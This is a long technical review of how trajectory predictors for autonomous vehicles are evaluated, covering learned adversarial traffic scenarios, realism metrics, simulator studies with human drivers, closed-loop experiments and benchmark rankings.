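A learned traffic model is closely related to a trajectory predictor. It takes a map and the recent motion of all the agents, and generates a possible future for the whole scene. *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) used one to turn ordinary recordings into near-crashes. Its method, STRIVE, starts from eight-second nuScenes scenes, keeps the first two seconds and alters the other six.

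The traffic model represents each agent's future as a short list of numbers, called a latent vector. A neural network converts the vector into accelerations, and a simple vehicle model converts those into a path that a car could drive. Changing the vectors changes the traffic, and the model estimates how probable each vector is, given the first two seconds.

In each round of the search, STRIVE generates the traffic, runs the planner in it, and adjusts the other agents' vectors to reduce a loss:

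L = L_adv + L_prior + L_init + L_coll

L_adv falls as other cars get closer to the ego vehicle. L_prior penalizes unlikely futures, L_init penalizes departures from the recording, and L_coll penalizes other cars for hitting one another or leaving the road.

STRIVE's search concentrates on whichever car is closest to causing a crash. It weights each car by e^(−d), where d is its distance in metres from the ego vehicle, and scales the weights to add up to 1. If one car is 2 m away and another is 6 m away at a given moment, their weights are 0.98 and 0.02. STRIVE also multiplies each car's L_prior and L_init penalties by one minus its weight, so the nearer car in this example receives only 2% of its normal penalties. Rempe and colleagues did this because their training data contained no collisions, and a large penalty for improbable driving made collisions hard to produce. The plausibility check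 is therefore weakest for the car that causes the crash. That car's motion is still physically possible, but the model provides little evidence that a person would drive that way.

A second search looks for a path the ego vehicle could have taken to avoid the crash. If it finds none, the researchers discard the scene, since even an excellent planner would have crashed.

Against a simple rule-based planner, STRIVE raised the share of scenes with a collision from 1.2% to 27.4%. The ego vehicle could have avoided 86.8% of those collisions. Another test, in which the ego vehicle replayed its recorded path, compared STRIVE with a method that altered a single car's accelerations without a learned traffic model. The attacking car's acceleration averaged 0.98 m/s² with STRIVE and 2.00 m/s² with the simpler method.

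STRIVE tests prediction and planning together. The rule-based planner forecast that other cars would follow their lanes, and it could not change lanes. Head-on crashes were the most common type, and no planner setting would have prevented most of them. A better forecast might not have prevented them either.

A fair test of a predictor alone on STRIVE's scenes would also start the forecast after the dangerous car has begun to behave differently. At the two-second mark, the predictor's input is identical in the original and altered scenes, so it doesn't indicate which future will follow.

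### Changing a recorded car's route

*MIXSIM*, by Suo, Wong and colleagues, presents a method for creating "what-if" versions of a traffic recording by separating each driver's route from how the driver follows it. MixSim first finds the sequence of lane segments that best explains each car's recorded track. A neural network then drives the car along that route, choosing its acceleration and steering at every step in response to surrounding traffic.

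MixSim uses the recorded routes to produce a reactive copy of the scene. It can also give a car another plausible route, such as one through an exit the car did not take, or search for the route that brings the car closest to hitting the ego vehicle.

The reactive copies preserve a car's route much better than its timing. In urban scenes from Argoverse 2, MixSim's cars were on average 5.0 m from their recorded positions after six seconds, compared with 14.5 m for cars driven by a combination of the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL. MixSim's error was mostly along the path (4.9 m) rather than sideways (0.7 m). Researchers should therefore score forecasts against the simulated motion rather than the recording, as with cars that a controller steers along their tracks.

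The team also tested how the traffic reacts when the ego vehicle behaves differently. When it braked unexpectedly on a highway, 2.9% of agents collided under log replay and 1.3% with MixSim. When it drove aggressively, the figures were 2.0% and 1.4%. Rule-based cars that kept to their recorded paths did slightly worse than log replay in the aggressive case, at 2.2%. Braking evidently isn't enough if a car can't also steer. These highway scenes came from another simulator, so they are weaker evidence about real traffic than the Argoverse 2 test.

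MixSim's search for dangerous routes caused a crash in 26.5% of attempts, compared with 43.7% for a search that could choose any trajectory within a car's steering and acceleration limits, but the attacking cars drove more normally with MixSim. Suo and colleagues measured this with Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. For acceleration, the divergence was 0.31 with MixSim and 0.57 with the freer search.

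More recently, researchers have tried to keep learned traffic realistic for longer. A model that learns by copying recordings makes small errors, which lead it into situations it never saw in training, where it makes larger ones. *ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the model practise in CARLA. Each simulated driver considers several possible trajectories and plays each one out step by step, while a predictor updates the other cars' motion after every step. At each step, the driver chooses the new option closest to its original plan, so a car that is trying out a lane change continues with it instead of drifting back to the most common behaviour. Chen and colleagues report that this made the traffic safer without making it less realistic.

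Other groups use language models to turn a written description, such as "an impatient driver", into actions. Ransiek and colleagues warn that these models can hallucinate and are often too slow to control a car at every step.

### Scoring simulated traffic for realism

Researchers usually call simulated traffic realistic if its overall statistics resemble those of recorded traffic. The best-known measure is the Sim Agents metric, which Waymo created for a public competition. A traffic model receives the opening of a recorded scene and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Software then measures features such as each agent's speed, acceleration, collisions, and distances to other agents and the road edge.

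For each feature, the software sorts the simulated values into a histogram and finds the share p that falls in the same bin as the recorded value. If the recorded car was travelling at 10 m/s and a quarter of the simulated speeds fall in that bin, p is 0.25. The score for one agent and one feature combines these shares over n time steps:

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

With shares of 0.5 and 0.125 at two steps, the score is 0.25. A weighted average over all the features gives a realism score between 0 and 1. Even a perfect model would usually score below 1, because each recording shows only one outcome.

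The metric is more useful than displacement error for judging traffic, since a simulated driver can turn right where the recorded driver turned left and still be realistic. *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving* (Yao, 2026) uses the Sim Agents metrics to compare models that generate whole traffic scenes. The thesis concludes that distance-based scores and tests on data similar to the training data may not reflect how plausible a model's traffic is.

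A model can have a high realism score and still simulate rare, dangerous scenes badly. If one scene in a thousand contains an emergency, a model that scores 0.8 on all the others and zero on the emergencies still averages 0.799. The collision feature doesn't solve this problem, because the recordings contain hardly any collisions. A model whose drivers always avoid a crash will do well on that feature, even if real drivers would sometimes react too late.

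The metric also can't be applied to a near-crash generated by a program such as STRIVE, because there is no recording to compare it with. Researchers can still compare the attacking car's acceleration and path curvature with those in ordinary traffic, as in MixSim. But real drivers in an emergency may brake and swerve far harder than usual, so a score that favours ordinary driving could favour the wrong behaviour.

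### People at the wheel

Human drivers can respond to an emergency without anyone first modelling their behaviour. Schumann and colleagues report that the left-turn data used for the attacks in the previous section, known as L-GAP, come from sixteen drivers who contributed an average of 64 turns each. The drivers turned either in front of or behind the oncoming car. The recorded positions were noisy, so the team smoothed them.

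L-GAP contains many examples of the same decision, which large road datasets rarely do. But its drivers only turn left or wait, and the oncoming car always goes straight at constant speed. The data therefore can't show how drivers respond when the other car slows down.

A similar experiment suggests that this response matters. In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles* (Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues, 2024), 19 people decided whether to turn left ahead of an automated car that was 4.5 or 5.5 seconds away. In some runs, the car braked at 4 m/s² for one second and then returned to its original speed. The braking raised the odds that a participant would turn first by about 65%. A brief acceleration had no clear effect. A predictor tested only on L-GAP could ignore changes in the ego vehicle's speed without losing accuracy.

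In *Risk-Aware Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Under Safety-Critical Scenarios* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2024), twelve volunteers drove in the CARLA simulator from a real vehicle cab on a moving platform. One withdrew with motion sickness. To create hazards, software chose the surrounding car with the highest collision risk and made it brake suddenly, cut in or merge dangerously. The 22.5 hours of recorded driving yielded 1,879 usable events, 38% of which ended in a collision.

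The paper compares the error (minADE) of MTR, a leading predictor, in normal and dangerous driving. It was 0.516 m on Waymo's data and nearly four times as high, 1.940 m, on the new dataset, counting only the collisions that took longest to develop, about 11% of the events. The error was 0.888 m in events without a collision and 0.123 m in collisions that happened within a second. A constant-velocity model had almost the same error in those fast collisions, because a car's path can't change much in so short a time.

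Wang and colleagues also retrained MTR on the simulator data before testing it there, so the comparison doesn't measure how a predictor trained on ordinary roads would perform in an emergency. Their model, which also receives an estimate of collision risk, reduced the error to 1.757 m in the slow-developing collisions and 0.752 m in the events without a collision.

A more widely useful contribution is their collision miss rate, the share of actual collisions in which none of the predictor's forecasts overlaps the other vehicle's path. A forecast that is half a metre off has the same displacement error whether it correctly warns of a crash or misses it.

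### Whether people drive the same way in a simulator

Researchers who study driving simulators distinguish absolute from relative validity. A simulator has absolute validity if people drive at the same speeds, leave the same gaps and react as quickly as they do on the road. It has relative validity if a change in the situation affects their driving in the same direction and to a similar degree as on the road. For example, if rain makes drivers increase their following distance by 20% both in the simulator and on the road, the simulator has relative validity for that effect, even if the distances in the simulator are all shorter.

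Relative validity is enough to learn whether a slowing car encourages others to turn, but testing a predictor requires nearly absolute validity because its error is measured in metres. If people brake half a second later in the simulator than on the road, a car travelling at 15 m/s will be 7.5 m further along when it starts to slow down.

The three experiments above collected data only in simulators, so they did not measure this difference. Some details suggest it could be large. Wang and colleagues' software created a dangerous event about every 39 seconds on average. Volunteers who face danger that often will probably expect it, and a crash cannot hurt them. Wang and colleagues report that their drivers accelerated, braked and turned much harder than those in Waymo's recordings. Danger is one likely reason, but their drivers were also in a simulator instead of on a real road, and the comparison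 can't separate the two effects.

The left-turn experiment by Zgonnikov and colleagues used a 55-inch screen and a gaming steering wheel, and all its volunteers were aged 22 to 28. Each faced 240 left turns. In 30% of the cases where they turned ahead of the oncoming car, they had started to press the accelerator before they could see it. Some drivers also creep forward at real junctions, but the repetition may have made the volunteers less careful.

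Road data can be used to check whether people drive realistically in a simulator. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) examined lane changes in Waymo's highway recordings. Drivers who cut in front of a Waymo car left a median gap of 7.6 m, compared with 9.6 m in front of a human-driven car. The difference remained when cases at similar speeds were compared. It may reflect trust in automated cars or the way Waymo's cars drive, but either way a realistic simulator should reproduce it. If volunteers in a simulator left gaps of 5 m in front of automated cars and 7 m in front of human-driven ones, the simulator would have reasonable relative validity but poor absolute validity.

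Alhuraish and colleagues also recommend calibrating traffic models for encounters with automated cars. A model trained only on encounters between human drivers would make other vehicles keep too far from the ego vehicle, so tests of a predictor in that traffic would include too few close cut-ins.

### When the predictor and the traffic share their training data

If a traffic model learned from the same recordings as the predictor, the two may share the same mistakes, a problem that the other three sources of traffic mostly avoid. For example, Waymo's recorded tracks appear to contain too few sudden stops, so a predictor trained on them may rarely forecast hard braking, and a traffic model trained on them may rarely produce it. The forecasts would then look accurate in simulation but be wrong when a real driver brakes hard.

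The simulated traffic and the predictor being tested can also use the same model design. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *TrajGen*, generate traffic with LaneGCN, which the Scenic platform tests as a predictor. LaneGCN's trajectories often left the road or collided, so the team added a penalty for leaving the road and trained a second model to avoid collisions. These corrections remove the obvious errors but not plausible ones, such as always predicting that a driver will yield, which a LaneGCN predictor trained on the same data would probably share.

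When a predictor and the simulated drivers are trained on the same recordings, good test results are harder to trust than bad ones. A good result may show only that the two models agree. Shared errors can't explain a bad result, although the simulated drivers may still have done something no person would do.

Training the traffic model on recordings from another city, made with different sensors and tracking software, would remove some of the errors it shares with the predictor. It would not remove errors caused by gaps in all such datasets, such as the scarcity of crashes. Human drivers are a more independent check if the predictor did not also learn from the simulator data. Researchers could run a predictor trained only on road recordings on Wang and colleagues' events, and then on the same events with learned traffic in place of the volunteers. If its error were much lower with the learned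 traffic, tests using that traffic would probably be missing some of the predictor's mistakes.

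## Experiments that let the predictor influence the driving

To find out how forecasts affect driving, researchers pair the same planner with several predictors in turn and run each pair in a simulator. They then compare how well each pair drives with the predictor's error on fixed recordings. In the main experiments so far, ranking the predictors by driving quality often gives a different order from ranking them by error, so low error on recordings does not reliably lead to good driving.

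### The dynamics gap

Suppose a recording shows the ego vehicle travelling along a main road at a constant 15 m/s while another car waits in a side road throughout. Predictor A forecasts that the other car will wait, while predictor B forecasts that it will pull out and end up 6 m further forward. Measured against the recording, A's final error is zero and B's is 6 m.

The result changes when the forecasts affect the driving. With predictor A, the planner keeps its speed, and the other driver waits for it to pass. With predictor B, the planner slows down, which opens a gap, and the other driver pulls out. Both forecasts come true, so both predictors now have an error near zero, but the ego vehicle makes faster progress with A. The recording contains no evidence of this because the ego vehicle never slowed down in it.

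Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, define the dynamics gap with two functions:

ego vehicle's next state = T₁(current situation, forecast)

other agents' next state = T₂(current situation)

The dynamics gap is the difference between T₁ on the road, where it is a planner that uses the forecast, and T₁ in a fixed dataset, where it returns the recorded state regardless of the forecast. The gap also affects the other agents, because their next states depend on a situation that the ego vehicle has changed. A simulator with reactive traffic closes this gap but leaves another, because its T₂ only approximates real drivers.

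### Eight predictors in simulated traffic

Tran and colleagues measured the gap in SUMMIT, a simulator built on CARLA with real maps but simulated traffic. The ego vehicle followed a 50 m path between random points, among randomly placed cars, cyclists and pedestrians. The team ran 50 scenarios for each predictor in each experiment. They had trained the predictors on nearly 60,000 scenes from the same simulator, so unfamiliar traffic is unlikely to explain a poor result.

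The eight predictors were two formulas (constant velocity and constant acceleration), two methods that look up similar past tracks, and four neural networks. The most complex networks were LaneGCN and HiVT, which use the map and the other agents' motion. Two further networks were too slow to drive with.

The experiments paired each predictor with two planners, RVO and DESPOT. RVO plans a short time ahead, treats the forecast as certain and requests one forecast per time step. DESPOT explores many possible futures before choosing an action and allows for uncertainty. Both planners controlled only the car's speed, while a separate controller steered.

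The driving score is the average of safety, efficiency and comfort. Efficiency is average speed, and comfort depends on jerk. Safety depends on how often another agent came within 1 m of the ego vehicle, because DESPOT rarely caused a collision. The team rescaled each part from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best, so a score is meaningful only relative to the others in the experiment.

In the first experiment, the simulator waited for each predictor to finish, however slow it was. ADE on the fixed recordings had no significant relationship with the driving score for either planner, and with DESPOT, larger errors tended to go with better driving. When the team instead calculated ADE from the forecasts each predictor made during the drives, lower error went with better driving for both planners.

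Tran and colleagues report that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. They base these figures on the correlation coefficient between prediction error and driving performance, which would be −1 if driving always improved in exact proportion as error fell. With RVO, the coefficient for fixed recordings was 1.00 away from −1, and measuring the error during driving moved it 0.77 closer. With DESPOT, it was 1.65 away and moved 1.16 closer, which gives 1.16 / 1.65, or 70.3%.

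These numbers imply coefficients during driving of about −0.77 with RVO and −0.51 with DESPOT. With only eight predictors, a coefficient must exceed about 0.71 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level, so the evidence is reasonably strong for RVO but only suggestive for DESPOT.

The percentages also aren't shares of a whole. Scoring the best of several forecasts instead of a single one moved the RVO coefficient by 0.70. Added to the 0.77 for the dynamics gap, this exceeds the entire mismatch, so the two effects must overlap. Counting only the agents that might affect the ego vehicle's plan had a smaller effect, 0.17 with RVO and 0.20 with DESPOT. The experiment supports the claim that the dynamics gap had the largest effect of the factors compared, but not that it explains exactly three quarters of the problem.

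A correlation between prediction error and driving quality also doesn't establish which one affects the other. A car that drives smoothly may cause less sudden braking around it, which would make the surrounding traffic easier to forecast, so good driving could be a cause of low error as well as a result of it. Measuring error during driving doesn't save any testing when choosing a predictor, because the same test already shows how well the car drove.

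A larger experiment also found a weak relationship between ADE and driving performance. In *Measuring What Matters*, Da, Isele and colleagues (2025) tested 9,059 scenarios based on real-world data. They argue that accuracy matters most in simple traffic such as a steady motorway, while at a busy junction the planner needs forecasts that cover every plausible manoeuvre. Their proposed score combines ADE with the spread of the forecasts, and gives spread more weight when a neural network rates the scene as critical. They report that this score matches driving performance better than error alone. However, they calculate spread from the area the forecasts cover, without checking whether anyone would drive there, so a predictor could raise that part of its score by scattering forecasts across a pavement.

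### Computing time

Tran and colleagues then limited the time available for forecasting. In real time, the planner has about 33 milliseconds for each step of the simulation. They also slowed the simulator to give the planner ten or thirty times as long. The table gives some of the driving scores with DESPOT.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Real time | 10 times as long | 30 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
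| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.771 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.774 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (a simple neural network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.753 | 0.766 |
| HiVT | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.730 | 0.753 |
| LaneGCN | 0.024 s | 0.637 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.648 | 0.692 |

DESPOT requests new forecasts repeatedly as it explores possible futures, so it can explore fewer of them with a slow predictor. In 33 milliseconds, the constant-velocity model can make about 33 forecasts one after another, and HiVT can make one. Given thirty times as long, HiVT can make about 41, and its score rises to 0.753, the same as the constant-velocity model's score in real time. This suggests that HiVT scored lower in real time mostly because it was slow, and that its extra complexity brought little benefit in SUMMIT's traffic, which may be easier to forecast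 with a simple formula than real traffic is.

The result does not hold for RVO, which makes only one forecast per step and performed the same in both kinds of experiment. A slow predictor would reduce driving performance much less with a planner like RVO.

A slow forecast can also harm driving by making the car act on old information. *SWIFT* (2026) tested this on 220 routes in CARLA with an end-to-end system, which turns camera images into driving commands. The system scored 75.6 with a delay of 0.1 s between observation and action, 50.2 with 0.5 s, and 11.3 with 1 s. With the 1 s delay, it successfully completed fewer than 1% of the routes. The delay also determined how often the system could make a decision, so the test doesn't separate the effect of late decisions from that of infrequent ones.

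*Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) reports a milder effect. Raising the processing rate from 1 to 20 frames per second improved the driving score by about 20%, and keeping the computing time steady mattered as well as keeping it short. Both tests covered whole driving systems, so their results reflect total delay, and a predictor would cause only part of it.

### Smaller predictors and perfect forecasts

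Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, ran a similar comparison in recorded scenes, using log replay in nuPlan, a simulator based on real driving logs. They tested three leading neural networks (MTR, Wayformer and AutoBot), a smaller version of each, and simple kinematic models that continue an agent's current motion. They also included an "oracle" that gives the planner each agent's recorded future. The oracle's forecasts are always exactly right because replayed agents never change their behaviour.

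Most nuPlan scenes involve little interaction, so the team selected 50 in which the ego vehicle and another agent were heading for the same point at nearly the same time. If d₁ and d₂ are their distances from that point and v₁ and v₂ their speeds, the difference in arrival time is:

|d₁/v₁ − d₂/v₂|

The team kept scenes where the difference between two road users' arrival times at the same point fell to 3 s or less. For example, a car 30 m away at 10 m/s would arrive in 3 s and a cyclist 10 m away at 5 m/s would arrive in 2 s, so the difference is 1 s.

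They also used two planners. The single-forecast planner, MPCC, considers only the most likely trajectory for each agent. The contingency planner, RBMPCC, makes a separate plan for each of several possible futures but starts them all the same way, so that it can postpone choosing between them. The nuPlan score runs from 0 to 1, and a collision that is the ego vehicle's fault reduces a scene's score to 0. In the table, minADE is measured on the fixed datasets used for training, and the last two columns give the score and the share of scenes with an at-fault collision.

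| Predictor | Parameters | minADE | Single-forecast planner | Contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | none | 0 m | 0.746, 12% | 0.881, 2% |
| MTR | 65.2 million | 0.60 m | 0.697, 12% | 0.818, 8% |
| MTR-Mini | 9.3 million | 0.64 m | 0.697, 16% | 0.850, 2% |
| Wayformer | 15.2 million | 0.50 m | 0.654, 14% | 0.837, 6% |
| Wayformer-Mini | 3.9 million | 0.53 m | 0.693, 10% | 0.836, 4% |
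| AutoBot | 1.5 million | 0.60 m | 0.585, 14% | 0.790, 8% |
| AutoBot-Mini | 0.74 million | 1.20 m | 0.580, 14% | 0.805, 4% |
| Kinematic models | none | 2.23–3.89 m | 0.697, 18% | 0.748, 4% |

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, yet it matched MTR's score with the single-forecast planner and beat it with the contingency planner. Bouzidi and colleagues suggest that the larger models may be overfitting to the benchmarks. The evidence that smaller models drive better is weak, because over 50 scenes, MTR's 8% collision rate and MTR-Mini's 2% amount to four collisions and one, a difference that chance could easily produce. It is safer to conclude only that the large cut in size did no measurable harm.

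Using a smaller version of MTR cut its time per forecast from 60 to 37 milliseconds, but using a smaller Wayformer cut it only from 21 to 20. The team explains that only MTR was large enough to use the graphics processor to its limit, and expects larger speedups on the weaker computers in production cars.

The oracle's results put an upper limit on what better prediction could achieve in this test. With the single-forecast planner, at-fault collisions occurred in 12% of scenes under both MTR and perfect forecasts, and prediction errors cannot have caused the six collisions that occurred with perfect forecasts. Replacing MTR with perfect forecasts raised the score by 0.049, while changing the planner and keeping the perfect forecasts raised it by 0.135.

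Prediction mattered more with the contingency planner. The planner's score rose from 0.748 with the kinematic models to between 0.790 and 0.850 with the neural networks. Its driving began to get worse only when the average prediction error during a drive exceeded about 1.3 m. A better predictor may therefore improve driving only up to a point, and only if the planner can use its predictions.

Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2025), in *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?*, found a similar limit in a much larger set of 1,118 nuPlan scenes. They tested PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner that follows lanes and forecasts that other agents will keep a constant velocity. Under log replay, it scored 92.8 out of 100 with these forecasts, 93.8 with perfect ones and 41.1 with none. The planner therefore needed rough forecasts, but perfect ones added only one point. Since these scenes contain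 little interaction, constant velocity is probably a good forecast in most of them.

When given perfect forecasts, DTPP, a learned planner that predicts and plans together, saw its score fall from 64.5 to 53.7. In one scene, it avoided a pedestrian when it used its own inaccurate forecasts but hit the pedestrian when it had the correct ones. A likely reason is that DTPP learned to judge its options using its own forecasts, so perfect forecasts were unfamiliar input. The range of available manoeuvres also limited the rule-based planner. When Distelzweig and colleagues gave it more to choose from, including changes to neighbouring lanes, its score on 80 harder scenes rose from 41.9 to as much as 63.7.

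A fixed perfect forecast exists only under log replay. When other agents react, the correct forecast depends on the ego vehicle's action, which is chosen after the forecast is made. In the side-road example, "the car will wait" and "the car will pull out" can both be correct, depending on what the ego vehicle does. In *INTERACT*, Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026) therefore have the predictor make a separate forecast for each of several manoeuvres the ego vehicle might choose. They argue that if the forecasts ignore the ego vehicle's plan, the planner in effect treats other road users as unable to react to it, and so drives too cautiously. At a busy merge, the car might wait for a gap that other drivers would have opened if it had started to move over.

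### Forecasts that change from moment to moment

A predictor makes a new forecast many times a second. If it keeps switching between predicting that a car will turn and that it will go straight, the planner may alternately brake and accelerate, even if each forecast is reasonable on its own. Researchers call the steadiness of successive forecasts temporal consistency. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* lists it among the qualities that standard open-loop tests miss.

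The two main experiments appear to disagree about how much temporal consistency matters for driving. Tran and colleagues found only a weak relationship between the two with either planner. Bouzidi and colleagues found that consistency mattered with the single-forecast planner, where the two AutoBot models had the least consistent forecasts and the lowest scores. It mattered much less with their contingency planner, so the disagreement is mainly about one of the four planners.

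Differences between that planner and the others could explain the result. It plans a whole trajectory around one forecast per agent, so a change in the most likely forecast can change the whole plan. RVO also uses a single forecast but looks only a short time ahead, where successive forecasts are usually similar. DESPOT and the contingency planner consider several futures. In addition, the planners in SUMMIT controlled only speed, so an unsteady forecast could not make the car swerve.

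The measurements differ too. Bouzidi and colleagues compare where two successive forecasts place an agent at the same moment, almost six seconds ahead, and divide the distance by the agent's speed. This captures changes at the far end of a forecast, which a planner with a short horizon would hardly use. The traffic also differed, since SUMMIT's agents can adapt when the ego vehicle hesitates and a replayed car behind it cannot. The same unsteady forecast could therefore harm the driving more under log replay.

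The case for consistency is also weaker than it first appears. The AutoBot models were also the worst at assigning probabilities to their forecasts, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two faults. Bouzidi and colleagues show an example in which changing forecasts cause jerky driving, but average jerk with AutoBot was 0.21 m/s³, only slightly more than the oracle's 0.19, so something other than jerky driving must account for most of AutoBot's low score.

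The disagreement most likely comes from differences between the planners, but nobody has isolated them. A direct test would be to add controlled amounts of flicker to one predictor's forecasts, without changing their average error, and run the altered forecasts with all four planners in both kinds of traffic.

### Training a model on the consequences of its forecasts

*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, by Yadav and Meisen, describes a way to train a model in the unfamiliar situations that its own forecasts can lead the car into. The model forecasts the ego vehicle's path, and the simulated car follows it. The model therefore does much of what a planner does, so the results are only indirect evidence about predictors of other road users.

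In training, the model first forecasts six seconds from a recorded scene. The simulator moves the ego vehicle along the first two seconds of that forecast, and the model forecasts again from the vehicle's new position. This happens twice. The recorded path remains the target each time, so the model learns to return to it after drifting away. A learned traffic model controls about half of the surrounding agents, and the rest repeat their recorded motion.

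Yadav and Meisen compared this model with one trained only on recordings. In each six-second run, the car followed the model's most likely forecast, which the model updated at a set interval. The table gives the share of runs with a collision in nuScenes and at one busy Frankfurt junction from DeepScenario, a dataset filmed by drones.

| Time between forecasts | nuScenes, recordings only | nuScenes, with simulation | Junction, recordings only | Junction, with simulation |
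|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 2.98% | 2.91% | 1.43% | 1.31% |
| 2 s | 2.49% | 2.18% | 3.19% | 1.33% |
| 1 s | 2.74% | 2.00% | 10.13% | 2.08% |
| 0.5 s | 3.95% | 3.10% | 14.04% | 5.81% |

The largest relative improvements, 27.0% on nuScenes and 79.5% at the junction, both occurred with a new forecast every second. For the model trained only on recordings, more frequent forecasts made collisions at the junction about ten times as common, even though they use newer information and should help the car avoid collisions. Each new forecast started from a position that earlier forecasts had produced, and small errors apparently accumulated, which an open-loop test would not have shown.

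The 79.5% figure depends on comparing the two models at a setting that suits one of them badly. If each model used its best interval, the collision rate would fall from 1.43% to 1.31% at the junction and from 2.49% to 2.00% on nuScenes. But a real car can't commit to a six-second path without checking it, so performance at short intervals matters more than the best-case comparison suggests.

Most of the benefit came from training the predictor on its own errors rather than from reactive traffic. On nuScenes, with one second between forecasts, training in simulation with only replayed agents reduced the collision rate from 2.74% to 2.24%. Making all the agents reactive reduced it to 2.10%, and using a mixture of replayed and reactive agents reduced it to 2.00%. These last two reductions are no larger than the typical variation between training runs.

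Reactive training helped most in the first second of a drive, when it reduced collisions by more than 23% compared with training among replayed agents. Between four and six seconds, training among replayed agents worked better. Yadav and Meisen suspect that their simulated drivers drift or become passive over time, while recorded drivers remain assertive.

### Log replay or reactive traffic

Yadav and Meisen tested only under log replay because a traffic model that kept yielding could have inflated their results. Bouzidi and colleagues chose replay so that every predictor would face the same traffic. With replay, the recorded motion also remains the correct answer for every forecast, and an oracle can show the most that prediction could achieve.

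The main drawback of replay is that it closes only half of the dynamics gap. A different forecast can change how the ego vehicle drives, but not how other road users respond. In the side-road example, the replayed car would stay where it was even if the ego vehicle slowed down to let it out, so predictor B would be wrong again. Replay would also penalize a predictor that correctly expects other drivers to make room for the ego vehicle.

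Replay can also make poor driving look good. Yadav and Meisen point out that a model can learn to wait passively for a merging gap that is certain to appear in the recording. On the road, the gap might depend on the car showing that it is about to merge.

Replay also causes the rear-end collisions that Li and colleagues found when they compared the two kinds of traffic. Only 6% of the replay collisions that were not the planner's fault followed braking harder than 4 m/s², so the ego vehicle usually only had to be further back than in the recording to be hit. Yadav and Meisen didn't separate collisions by fault in their rates, so some of their collisions may be of this kind. On nuScenes, at least, both models stayed equally close to the recorded path, so the difference between them there probably has another cause.

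Reactive agents respond to the test car, which removes most of these rear-end collisions. But every result then depends on how realistic the agents are, and two predictors no longer face identical traffic. Many simulators make only some of the agents reactive. In nuPlan, described in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), reactive cars follow the centre of their lane using the Intelligent Driver Model, while pedestrians and cyclists repeat their recorded motion because the developers considered their behaviour too uncooperative to model.

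Simulated traffic can lower a score even when the driving stays the same. *CaRL* (2025) reports that the recorded human drives in nuPlan score 93.5 among replayed agents but only 80.3 among reactive ones. Once the reactive cars depart from the recording, the fixed human path no longer fits the traffic around it, so the score falls even if those cars behave sensibly. The drop therefore reflects how far the traffic has moved from the recording, and only partly how unrealistic the traffic is.

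Replayed traffic is a reasonable choice for ordinary scenes, where the ego vehicle stays close to its recorded path. In the 2025 experiments by Distelzweig and colleagues on the 1,118 ordinary scenes, perfect forecasts never raised a planner's score by more than 1.4 points in either replayed or reactive traffic. At a merge or an unprotected turn, the outcome depends on who gives way, and only reactive traffic can test that. Running the same predictors in both kinds of traffic would help to separate the two sources of error. If one predictor drives better than another only among reactive agents, the next step is to check whether those agents yield as real drivers do.

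## Studies that compare rankings across benchmarks

Running every new predictor in a simulator takes a lot of computing, so developers usually compare models by their ranks on public benchmarks. This works only if models that rank higher also lead to better driving. The studies that have checked this mostly ranked planners, so their results apply to predictors only by analogy. In those studies, distance from a recorded path was a poor measure of driving quality, and scores based on collisions and progress were better.

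### How close the leading predictors are

A component benchmark tests one module alone. For predictors, the organizers publish the opening of each recorded scene and hide the rest. Developers submit forecasts, and a server scores them. Waymo's benchmark requires forecasts for up to eight agents per scene, according to its *Motion Prediction* page. The Argoverse 2 test set contains 24,984 scored agents, according to *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026). In the nuScenes benchmark, predictors use two seconds of motion to forecast the next six. *SHARP* (2026) points out that the standard tests divide each scene into past and future at only one moment, so they can't measure temporal consistency.

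The top-ranked models have nearly equal errors. Bouzidi and colleagues reported in 2025 that errors differed by less than 15 cm among the top 100 entries on Argoverse 2, and by 8 cm among the top 20 on Waymo's leaderboard. Waymo is holding no formal challenges in 2026, but its leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. *MoCAR* (Xu, Cheng and Sester, 2026) lists published Argoverse 2 test scores for single models, and the best three are within 1 cm of one another. The table shows those three and QCNet, an older model. The third column gives the final error of the most likely forecast, and the fourth gives minFDE on the original Argoverse, where the models forecast three seconds ahead without retraining.

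| Predictor | minFDE, six forecasts | FDE, likeliest forecast | minFDE on original Argoverse | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DONUT | 1.16 m | 4.06 m | 1.58 m | 127 ms |
| DeMo | 1.17 m | 3.74 m | 2.03 m | not reported |
| MoCAR | 1.17 m | 4.08 m | 1.24 m | 67 ms |
| QCNet | 1.29 m | 4.30 m | 1.55 m | 36 ms |

A 1 cm lead could be due to chance. If errors vary by about 1.5 m from agent to agent, the average over 24,984 agents has a standard error of about 1 cm. A 15 cm lead is probably real, but it is smaller than the typical position error of the pedestrian tracker described earlier.

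The three leaders are much further apart on the other measures. DeMo's error is 32 cm lower than DONUT's when only the most likely forecast is scored, which matters for a planner that uses only that forecast. On the original Argoverse, DeMo is the worst of the four and MoCAR is clearly the best. Xu and colleagues ran that test themselves, and they had added position noise to MoCAR's training data, which helped it on that dataset.

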